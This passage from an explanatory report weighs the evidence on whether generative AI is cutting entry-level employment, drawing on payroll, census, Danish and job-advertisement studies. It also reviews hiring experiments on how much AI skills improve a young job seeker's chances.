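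| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. Exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to them than others, because high rates hit jobs such as construction hardest. The economists acknowledge that the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to software firms that had relied on low rates. A stronger argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

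Over-hiring by technology firms can't be the whole explanation either, because the gap is about as large without computing occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. But the timing is also a problem for AI as an explanation. Among young workers, employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That lead had disappeared by November 2022 and has since become a deficit of about 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a boom should only return employment to its old level, but here relative employment fell well below it.

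That is a good argument against a simple correction. Yet exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 0.45 points a month before and 0.4 after, so the decline didn't speed up when ChatGPT arrived. AI could have taken over as the cause just as the correction ended, but a single cause that began before 2022 would produce much the same pattern.

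Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reported that after they adjusted for changes at each firm, the decline in employment among young workers exposed to AI became notable only in 2024. They attribute at least part of the earlier decline to other causes. A 2024 start is also more plausible for an effect of AI, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks of its release.

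Education is the hardest objection to answer, because adjusting for it halves the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. In a second sample, of firms followed only since 2021, the remaining gap is 6 points and not statistically significant. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs partly compares graduates with everyone else. We can't tell from the data whether something else hurt graduates, such as poorer learning during the pandemic, or whether the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, because generative AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach.

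Exposed jobs that don't need a degree have also lost young workers. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are college graduates, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this difference appeared among workers up to age 30. This is evidence against the suggestion that a general hiring freeze hits exposed occupations harder only because their recruits start work later, after college.

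Two other economists, Lambert and Schindler, found that remote work accounted for the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method, as closely as they could, to the ADP records and found that AI exposure kept its effect while remote work lost most of its own. Lambert and Schindler used job postings and professional profiles from social media, so the conflict comes mainly from the different data.

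Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. On whether AI is causing these changes, they write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

### Whether the gap exists outside the payroll sample

Large firms and jobs with high AI exposure are overrepresented among ADP's clients compared with the US economy. The economists therefore compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the latest year available, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll sample and 2.2 points in the national survey. The survey result is consistent with anything from a 5.5-point disadvantage to a 1.1-point advantage for exposed workers.

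The two sources disagree much less about office work than about everything else. A minus sign in the table means that exposed occupations grew less:

| Sector | Payroll sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23 points | −21 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −11 points | −5 points* |
| Leisure and other services | −8 points | −2 points* |
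| Goods production | −4 points | +6 points* |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The national figures support a large gap in white-collar industries but contradict one in schools, hospitals and government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers may explain part of the contradiction. Without weights, the national gap is about 4 to 5 points, still far below the payroll figure. Applying the 19% to all young Americans would therefore be a mistake.

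Most studies of the whole workforce find little effect of AI on employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists several, including work by the Budget Lab at Yale that found hardly any relationship between AI exposure and total employment. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that unemployment has risen among workers in the most exposed occupations, but no faster than among the least exposed. These results are consistent with lower employment among beginners in exposed jobs, because beginners are a small share of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of the payroll sample. If 57% of them are in exposed jobs and employment there falls by 11%, total employment falls by less than half a percent (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.005).

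The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a different objection. Unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees, though those without are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. The institute concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. This is persuasive for young people in general, whose job market would probably be poor even without ChatGPT, but less so for exposed occupations, where AI could be making a bad market worse.

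### Denmark, where adopting AI seems to make no difference

Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could test this in Denmark, where official registers record everyone's job, pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the first version of their study, draws on two surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The researchers linked the answers to the registers, then compared changes in pay and hours between people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that hadn't.

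The current version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), again finds little effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. Its estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The revision adds evidence that the work itself changed. Employers had created new tasks, such as checking what AI produces. Workers who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, though too few had done so to raise average earnings.

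Young Danes in exposed occupations have also fallen behind, according to the Stanford lab's account of the study, but the changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged AI use. If AI were replacing Danish beginners, the losses should have been larger at firms that encouraged its use. An earlier abstract likewise reports no effect in early-career jobs.

This could still be consistent with a real effect in the United States, for two reasons. First, the Danish estimates run for only two years after the launch, to about the end of 2024, and the American within-firm estimates show little before 2024. AI agents that can finish a day's programming came later still. Second, whether a firm encourages AI may be a poor measure of whether it uses AI to save labour, since employees use chatbots whether or not the boss approves. A third study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, found the opposite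 of the Danish result. In the United States, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a company that already planned to employ fewer juniors would have a good reason to buy it. The comparison would then wrongly attribute the fall in junior employment to AI.

### What happened to graduates of exposed majors

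Payroll records track jobs, so they don't show what happens to graduates who never get a job in their field. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) avoided this problem in *Graduating Into Disruption* by tracking people instead. They scored each college major by the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates had typically entered. They based the scores on the jobs of earlier graduates, so AI itself couldn't have altered the scores. They then tracked graduates' employment and earnings in Census Bureau records from before and after late 2022.

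New graduates of the most exposed majors did worse. In the version the bureau released in September 2026, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) reports that many ended up in retail and food service. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) compares the result for some majors, especially computer science, to graduating into a major recession.

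If one graduate in ten took a $35,000 job in a shop instead of a $60,000 job as an analyst, average earnings for the major would fall by about 4%. That is only a third of the 13% fall, so either many more graduates changed sector or pay also fell for those who didn't. Graduates changing sector would also explain how the payroll study could find steady salaries, since junior analysts' pay may not have changed even though fewer graduates now earn it.

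Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, which is older and undated, argued against AI as the cause because graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years and the majors most exposed to AI weren't consistently the worst off. The Census records deserve more weight on how exposed majors fared, since they are newer and cover both employment and earnings, but they don't rebut the point about graduates' longer decline. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the new research strengthens the case that AI played a role but still sees the technology industry's hiring correction as another cause. Computer science is both highly exposed to AI and unusually dependent on firms that over-hired in 2021, so its graduates would have suffered from either.

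Graduates' job prospects have worsened in ways the unemployment rate may not show, because official statistics count a computer science graduate serving coffee as employed. Fairlie and Wu's finding that graduate unemployment hadn't risen significantly by summer 2026 is therefore compatible with this decline. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have also moved towards blaming AI in part. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, sees evidence that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

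### Job advertisements and missing office jobs

Some evidence comes from Switzerland, where the recruitment site Jobs.ch analysed 7.3 million job advertisements from 2019 to 2025. The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters* reports that the number of advertisements for career starters in 2025 was just under a third below the average for 2019 to 2022. The drop was steepest in fields exposed to AI, such as administration, finance, marketing and IT, where the junior share of advertisements fell by 16% and the senior share rose by 26%.

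These numbers imply that much of the fall in junior advertisements came from a fall in advertisements overall. If junior advertisements in exposed fields dropped by about a third, and their share of all advertisements by 16%, then the total must have dropped by about a fifth (0.67 / 0.84 ≈ 0.80). Senior advertisements, whose share rose by 26%, would have stayed at about the same number (0.80 × 1.26 ≈ 1.0). So employers seem to have protected senior hiring in a weak market and cut the rest. AI could explain that choice, but so could caution, because a firm that can afford only one recruit may prefer one who needs no training. Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because a firm may post ten advertisements for one job or hire a former intern without advertising.

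*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of white-collar employment in the United States by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the workforce. Employment is about 31.9 million, 1.5 million lower than if it had kept growing at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The researchers argue that the gap comes from people firms never hired, not from dismissals. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

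The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the choice of trend. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used the growth rate from 2015 to 2019, a steady 1.9% a year, and got a shortfall roughly twice as large as the lower estimate. Over seven years, assuming annual growth of 1.3% instead of 1.9% lowers the expected number of jobs by about 4%, or some 1.4 million on a base of this size. Neither calculation can identify the cause, and the paper with the lower estimate lists interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring as possible ones.

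Their figures for beginners are more modest than the headline number. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, that share barely changed. An 8% drop would lower a 20% share to 18.4%, for example. Firms in those industries may also have posted fewer jobs of every kind, which the share wouldn't show.

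### What employers and forecasters expect

The British and NBER surveys discussed earlier found that employers expect large changes in general but small ones at their own firms. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested whether learning more about automation would change employers' plans. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they used Germany's official register of tax advisers to survey members of the profession. Respondents guessed what share of the work in four occupations software could do. A randomly chosen three-quarters then saw official estimates beside some or all of their guesses. The official figure was 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers.

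Most employers had guessed too low, and the information raised their estimates, especially for clerks. It didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss, or the firms' real vacancies, which Brüll and colleagues also checked. Employers did expect higher revenue and profits, but almost no increase in wages. German tax firms have long struggled to recruit clerks, and because their fees are largely fixed, they earn more by serving more clients, so automation should do little harm to jobs there. Firms that already used AI regularly planned fewer dismissals and also less hiring, which resembles the American payroll pattern.

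In one forecast for the next decade, the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) says the US economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers (the range is 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Office support, retail and sales are among the occupations forecast to shrink, which is bad news for graduates of exposed majors who have taken shop work while they wait for something better.

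In testimony to the US Senate, Heck identified five of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure as "gateway" jobs, which lead to better ones. They include secretaries, bookkeepers and customer service workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that demand for all five will fall over the next decade.

AI companies publish the most pessimistic numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic described three levels of disruption to the US job market, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that a fifth of white-collar jobs could disappear within four years. That is a scenario, which describes what would follow from certain assumptions without estimating how likely they are to hold. Anthropic knows more than most about what its next models can do, but not about how quickly accountants will be willing to use them.

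### How the fears compare with the findings

The evidence fits some of the fears described in this report much better than others:

| Fear | What labour-market data show so far |
|---|---|
| AI is making it harder for beginners to get a first job | Supported for exposed white-collar jobs in the US, though other causes contributed |
| AI will take the job I have now | Little support, since young workers in exposed jobs aren't leaving or losing them more often |
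| AI is destroying jobs across the economy | No support up to June 2026 |
| AI will leave fewer jobs in 20 years | The data can't say |

The fear of not getting a first job has the best support. Computing students have particular reason to worry, since both the payroll records and the study of college majors show large losses for beginners in their field. Employment 19% below its expected level means that exposed occupations have about four young workers for every five they would have had if growth had kept pace. That is serious for the fifth worker, but most of the openings remain. If the adjustments for education are right, or the national survey is more accurate than ADP's records, the loss outside white-collar industries is much smaller or doesn't exist.

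Young people without degrees also have some reason to worry, because the number of young workers has fallen in exposed jobs that don't require a degree, such as customer service. This may explain why the Harvard poll found them almost as likely as college students to expect AI to take opportunities from them.

Young workers' fear of losing their current jobs to AI goes beyond the evidence. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 26% of the youngest employed adults were worried that AI would make their job obsolete, although separations among young workers have fallen. The 27% of young Americans who told Axios that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI may have been describing real cases, but the payroll records show no wave of such losses. Workers do have another reason to worry, because anyone who loses a job when firms are hiring little will find it harder to get another.

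The data also don't yet support the idea that AI will soon remove most entry-level office jobs. Amodei forecast that half of them could go within about five years. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has been shrinking by 3.8% a year. Five years at that rate would remove about 18% of the jobs (1 − 0.962⁵ ≈ 0.18). Removing half would take a fall of about 13% a year, more than three times as fast. The decline could speed up that much, because AI agents improved greatly during 2026 and the payroll figures stop in June. A firm that started using agents in the spring may not change its graduate intake until the following year.

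Most surveys ask about things that no existing data can test. The Pew question covers the next 20 years, while the studies cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release. California State University's survey statement about "job security" was too vague for any employment figure to show whether respondents were right. Educators' fears for their own jobs are also hard to check, because the studies' evidence of job losses concerns people in their early twenties, mostly in office work.

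Most of the studies are also American. Britain, where more than half of students expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates, has a different job market and different reasons for weak hiring. The Danish result shows that a gap among beginners can appear where firms' use of AI doesn't seem to explain it.

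## Whether AI skills improve a job seeker's chances

Payroll records don't list skills, so they can't show whether young people who know AI do better than those who don't. Experiments can test this by showing recruiters CVs that differ mainly in whether they mention AI. In most of these experiments, AI skills help an applicant, but far less than published pay figures suggest.

### What recruiters chose

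*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports an experiment run in August and September 2025 with 1,725 people who had hiring experience, nearly all in Britain and the United States. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and chose one applicant from each pair to invite to an interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. In many pairs the applicants were equally qualified, but only one had AI skills suited to the job, such as automated reporting for an office assistant.

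Recruiters choosing between two CVs picked the one with AI skills about 58% to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean they had no preference. They picked it 60% to 72% of the time for software engineers, 55% to 60% for office assistants and 50% to 62% for graphic designers, depending on whether the applicant had a certificate. About 44% of recruiters judging designers wrote negative comments about AI skills, compared with 22% of those judging engineers.

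An applicant with AI skills can be chosen by 60% of recruiters in the experiment even if most recruiters have no preference. Suppose 20 out of 100 recruiters prefer that applicant and the other 80 pick at random. The applicant gets 20 + 40 = 60 votes. Outside the experiment, those 80 could invite both applicants or neither, so a 60% result doesn't mean a 60% chance of an interview. In the applicants' game described earlier, learning AI was worthwhile only if it gave a better than 60% chance against an equal rival, and only the engineers' chance was clearly above that.

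Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly picked engineers with AI skills almost 75% of the time. Those who used it monthly or less picked applicants with AI skills only 50% to 55% of the time, regardless of the job. Microsoft, which sells AI software, funded the study.

### Whether a certificate mattered

Some of the CVs claimed AI skills, while others added a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university. Between equally qualified applicants, a certificate made little difference.

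Stephany and colleagues report an exception for office assistants without a degree, who gained most from a university certificate, but the evidence for this is thin. On their scale, the estimated effect was 1.02 for the certificate and 0.93 for simply claiming the skills, a difference of about two percentage points in the probability of an invitation. Each estimate had a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

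Software engineers who were older or less educated than their rival did better when their CVs simply claimed AI skills than when they listed any certificate. The CVs that simply claimed the skills also mentioned AI in the descriptions of past jobs, which recruiters may have counted as experience. This evidence gives students no good reason to pay for a certificate instead of using AI in a real project.

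AI skills helped disadvantaged applicants more. Applicants aged about 60 were chosen over 32-year-olds 30% to 38% of the time when neither had AI skills. Older engineers with a company or university certificate were chosen 44% to 50% of the time.

### AI skills against other skills

Real applicants differ in many ways at once. Fleck, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Prompting Skills*, allowed for this in a discrete-choice experiment with 992 German firms. Managers chose repeatedly between two trained workers with five years' experience, who differed in gender, expected salary, social skills, fit with the job and prompting skills, meaning the ability to give generative AI clear instructions. The researchers also worked out how much extra salary each skill was worth to employers:

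| Applicant's skills | Change in chance of selection | Change in salary employers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate prompting skills instead of low | +4 points | +2.0% |
| High prompting skills instead of low | +5 points | +2.5% |
| High social skills instead of low | +34 points | +14.6% |
| Slight gap in the skills of the occupation | −14 points | −6.3% |
| Considerable gap in those skills | −32 points | −13.6% |

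An applicant who is good at prompting but slightly short of the skills an occupation requires would have to ask for about 4% less pay to be as attractive to employers as a fully qualified applicant who is poor at prompting. Fleck and colleagues found no significant evidence that employers minded such a gap less when the applicant was good with AI. So if practicing with AI leaves a student slightly worse at her subject, as the San José State University student feared, she loses more with employers than she gains from the AI skill.

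High prompting skills had a larger effect, about 9 points, in firms with more than 250 employees and in firms that used AI in production or data analysis or planned to. The sample came from a random survey of about 4,000 firms, but a technical fault and missing answers removed three-quarters of them.

The gain is smaller than in the study by Stephany and colleagues, probably because the applicants also differed in many other ways. A mild preference for AI skills decides between otherwise equal applicants, but it rarely outweighs a large difference in social skills. *Contrary To Popular Belief, Employers Value Human Skills Over AI Expertise* (Michelle, December 2026) describes another employer survey with the same ranking.

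### Applications to real jobs

In *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 CVs to real vacancies in Britain and randomly added advanced AI qualifications, which the advertisements hadn't asked for, to some of them. They measured interview invitations, not hiring. Across all the jobs, the qualifications made no statistically significant difference to invitations. They helped in engineering and marketing, but when researchers test several fields separately, one or two can look significant by chance.

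This result is less of a contradiction than it seems. Suppose 8% of ordinary CVs lead to an interview. A CV that is chosen in 60% of paired comparisons has 1.5 times the odds of success, which would raise the interview rate to about 11.5%. With roughly 590 CVs in each group, a study would have only about an even chance of detecting that rise. The applications also date from 2021, before ChatGPT, when an AI qualification suggested a specialist and few employers wanted one for an ordinary job. Nobody has yet published the test needed to settle the matter, one that uses real vacancies and everyday generative AI skills.

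### Why the pay premium is misleading

The best-known figure in favour of learning AI comes from PwC, a consulting and accounting firm. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), based on more than a billion job advertisements, reports that jobs asking for AI skills pay 62% more on average, up from 57% a year earlier. The premium ranges from 16% to 118% depending on the sector.

PwC calculates the wage premium for AI skills by comparing the average pay in a sector's job advertisements that ask for at least one AI skill with the average pay in all its other advertisements. A law firm's machine-learning engineer therefore falls in the first group and its receptionist in the second, although PwC illustrates the premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. PwC acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for education, experience or location.

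A premium of this size can appear even if AI skills add nothing to anyone's pay. Suppose a sector pays analysts $90,000 and clerks $50,000, whether or not they know AI. If nine in ten advertisements that list AI skills are for analysts, the average salary in those advertisements is $86,000. If only one in ten of the others is for an analyst, their average is $54,000. The premium is 59%, but a clerk who learned AI would still earn $50,000.

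The British figures suggest that the mix of jobs affects the pay premium for AI skills. Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026) reports that PwC's estimate of this premium for Britain tripled in one year, from 11% to 34.2%, while the number of advertisements for AI skills rose from about 112,000 to 180,000. A change in which jobs firms were advertising is a more likely explanation than a tripling in the value of knowing AI.

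The premium shrinks as the comparison becomes more careful:

| What is compared | Extra pay |
|---|---|
| Advertisements that ask for AI skills and all others in the sector (PwC) | 62% |
| Advertisements that ask for AI skills and comparable jobs (research cited by Stephany and colleagues) | about 20% |
| The same invented applicant with high and low prompting skills (Fleck and colleagues) | 2.5% |

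The 20% figure still can't show how much a particular person would gain. Stephany and colleagues note that people with AI skills may be more motivated or have gone to more selective universities, so employers might have paid them more anyway. The Danish study in the previous section found hardly any change in average earnings among people who had started to use chatbots. An ordinary student who learns to use ChatGPT well should expect a gain closer to the 2.5% than to the 62%.

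PwC also has an interest in the result. It advises companies on AI and on their workforces, and one of the study's listed advisers is the PwC partner who leads its work on Britain's AI Skills Hub, a training programme. The study's data come from Lightcast, which sells data on job advertisements. PwC tells workers that the findings support the saying that people lose their jobs to someone who knows how to use AI, but advertised pay doesn't show who lost a job to whom.

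### How many entry-level jobs ask for AI skills

Official vacancy statistics generally count jobs by industry or occupation, not by the skills employers want, so the main figures for graduates come from a trade body. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) represents US graduate recruiters and college careers offices. It put questions to employers in fall 2025, for NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025), and again the following spring, for NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025*:

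| What employers reported | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that require AI skills | 13.3% | 35% |
| Entry-level job descriptions that mention AI skills | 10.5% | 16.5% |

The 35% figure covers entry-level jobs, while NACE labels the earlier 13.3% simply as "jobs". NACE compares the two directly, but part of the rise could come from a change in what employers were asked. The rise in job descriptions is smaller and probably more reliable.

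Only 185 employers took part in the spring survey, according to College Help Guide (2026). NACE reports that of the 160 who answered a question about candidates, 28% were looking for people with AI skills, 42.5% weren't and the rest were unsure. Even in a random sample of that size, the 28% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The share of jobs that require AI skills can be higher than the share of employers who look for them if those employers have more openings, but the difference may also mean that employers use "require" loosely. NACE's page for the survey, *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026), lists Jobscan, which sells software for improving CVs, as a sponsor.

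If the figures are right, more than half of the entry-level jobs that require AI skills don't mention them in the job description. Applicants can't tell which jobs those are, so they have a reason to list AI skills on every CV. But nearly 60% of employers also said they gave interns projects that use AI, so many beginners can learn on the job.

Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) reports that only 33% of NACE survey respondents graduating in 2025 had used AI in their job search, mostly to write cover letters, prepare for interviews and create CVs.

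### Why the advantage shrinks as use spreads

To see how quickly the advantage of AI skills could disappear as other applicants learn them, suppose that recruiters always have the 60–40 preference found in the CV experiment, so an applicant with AI skills is 1.5 times as likely to get an interview as one without. Suppose also that the number of interviews is fixed, and that applicants get 8 interviews per 100 applications on average. The result for each group depends on how many applicants have AI skills:

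| Share of applicants with AI skills | Interviews per 100 applications, with AI skills | Interviews per 100 applications, without |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Almost all | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The first people to learn AI get 50% more interviews than the average applicant. Once almost everyone has learned it, those early learners are back to 8 interviews, while applicants who haven't learned it have dropped from 8 to 5.3. AI skills can therefore give early learners an advantage, as enthusiasts say, and later leave people without them behind, as students fear.

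The 60–40 preference could grow as more recruiters use AI, because recruiters who use it tend to value it more in applicants. Stephany and colleagues expect that the penalty for lacking AI skills may rise for this reason. The preference could also shrink if recruiters stop believing applicants' claims about their skills. *Defeated Job Applicants Are Turning to Skills Manifesting* (Manning, 2026) describes a survey by the CV company Resume Genius in which 36% of applicants admitted listing skills that they didn't have but planned to learn if hired.

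The AI skills that employers want may be changing. Past the Bots' *From 'AI Literacy' to Hands-On AI Skills* (2026) cites data from Workday, which sells software for managing staff. Demand for basic AI skills, such as simple prompting, peaked in January 2026 and then fell by 25%. Demand for hands-on skills, such as building AI tools and automating work, rose by 51% between September 2025 and July 2026. Employers may ask for prompting less often because they assume everyone can do it, or because they decided it wasn't worth much. In either case, a student who lists "ChatGPT" as a skill gains less than before. Past the Bots sells help with CVs, so it benefits if job seekers think theirs are out of date.

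The field experiment in Britain fits the same argument. In an exploratory analysis, Firpo and colleagues found that employers responded more strongly to AI qualifications in industries less exposed to AI. An AI qualification may have stood out more where fewer applicants had one, though other differences between industries could also explain the result.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a freelancing platform that offered workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool raised the chance of a reply from an employer by 0.38 percentage points, on a base of about 7.4%. That is about one extra reply for every 260 applications, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

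Widespread use of AI in job applications may hurt the best applicants. A good cover letter used to show that its writer was able and had made an effort. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert modelled a market in which AI removes that information. According to the website The State of AI, employers in the simulated market hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before generative AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. An able student may therefore gain little from polishing a letter with AI and lose a good deal when other applicants do the same.

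Employers can respond by relying less on CVs and more on interviews, tests or samples of work. In Barth (2026), *AI is devaluing resumes, masking identify top talent, research finds*, only a third of 998 hiring managers were very confident that CVs reflected applicants' true skills. Criteria Corp, which co-produced that research, sells tests for job applicants and so benefits from such doubts.

### One applicant's chances and a whole occupation's future

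People who urge students to learn AI often confuse the claim that AI skills help an applicant beat other applicants with the claim that those skills keep an occupation from shrinking. If the number of junior analyst jobs fell by half in five years, a student could be twice as likely as her rivals to get one and still be worse off than graduates were five years earlier.

The experiments support the claim that AI skills help applicants, though the gain is modest. They can't test the claim about occupations, because exactly one applicant in each pair of CVs got the invitation, however much either knew about AI.

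Several findings count against the idea that AI skills protect an occupation. One is the sharp fall in junior employment at US firms that adopted AI, described in the previous section. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified those firms by their advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into the firm's work. AI skills helped the integrators get jobs, but the same firms still employed fewer juniors. The study doesn't show how many of the juniors they would otherwise have employed had AI skills.

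PwC found a similar pattern. Worldwide, job advertisements that ask for AI skills rose by 69% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 9% for all advertisements. But in the four countries where PwC could track beginners' jobs for longest, advertisements for beginners had stopped growing only in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. PwC warns that AI may not be the cause. Computing students probably know AI better than most other students, but the payroll study and the research on college majors both found large losses among beginners in computing.

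The case that AI skills protect jobs is weaker, but it has some support. *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* analysed 75 million job advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Between 2018 and 2023, advertisements for occupations exposed to AI increased, and those that required AI skills rose by 29%. But the data end about a year after ChatGPT came out, and they don't show that workers' AI skills caused the growth in exposed occupations. AI skills could protect jobs if customers responded as in the hopeful version of the market-research example, but a student can't make customers respond that way by taking a course.

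Some entry-level jobs are growing, but they require more than AI skills. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) reports that US entry-level roles that are exposed to AI and require traditionally senior skills have grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level roles have declined by 10%. In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the skills new to entry-level job advertisements were traditionally senior ones, such as leadership and strategic decision-making, compared with 7% in the least exposed. In Axios' *The big college major rethink*, business school dean Casey Evans says employers now expect new graduates to manage AI agents and to defend their work in discussion.

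The demand for judgement is hard to meet because people usually learn it by doing the junior work that firms now give to AI. A student can learn to write a good prompt in a few weeks, but probably not to notice that a plausible forecast rests on the wrong assumption.

*AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a registered experiment, should provide better evidence on individual applicants. Randomly chosen applicants will complete an AI course before a real recruitment process, and the researchers will compare who gets hired and how well they work. Because vacancies are limited, the trained applicants could do better partly at the expense of the others. To learn whether AI skills protect jobs in an occupation, researchers would have to train most of its workers in some places and not in others, then count the jobs in each place a few years later.
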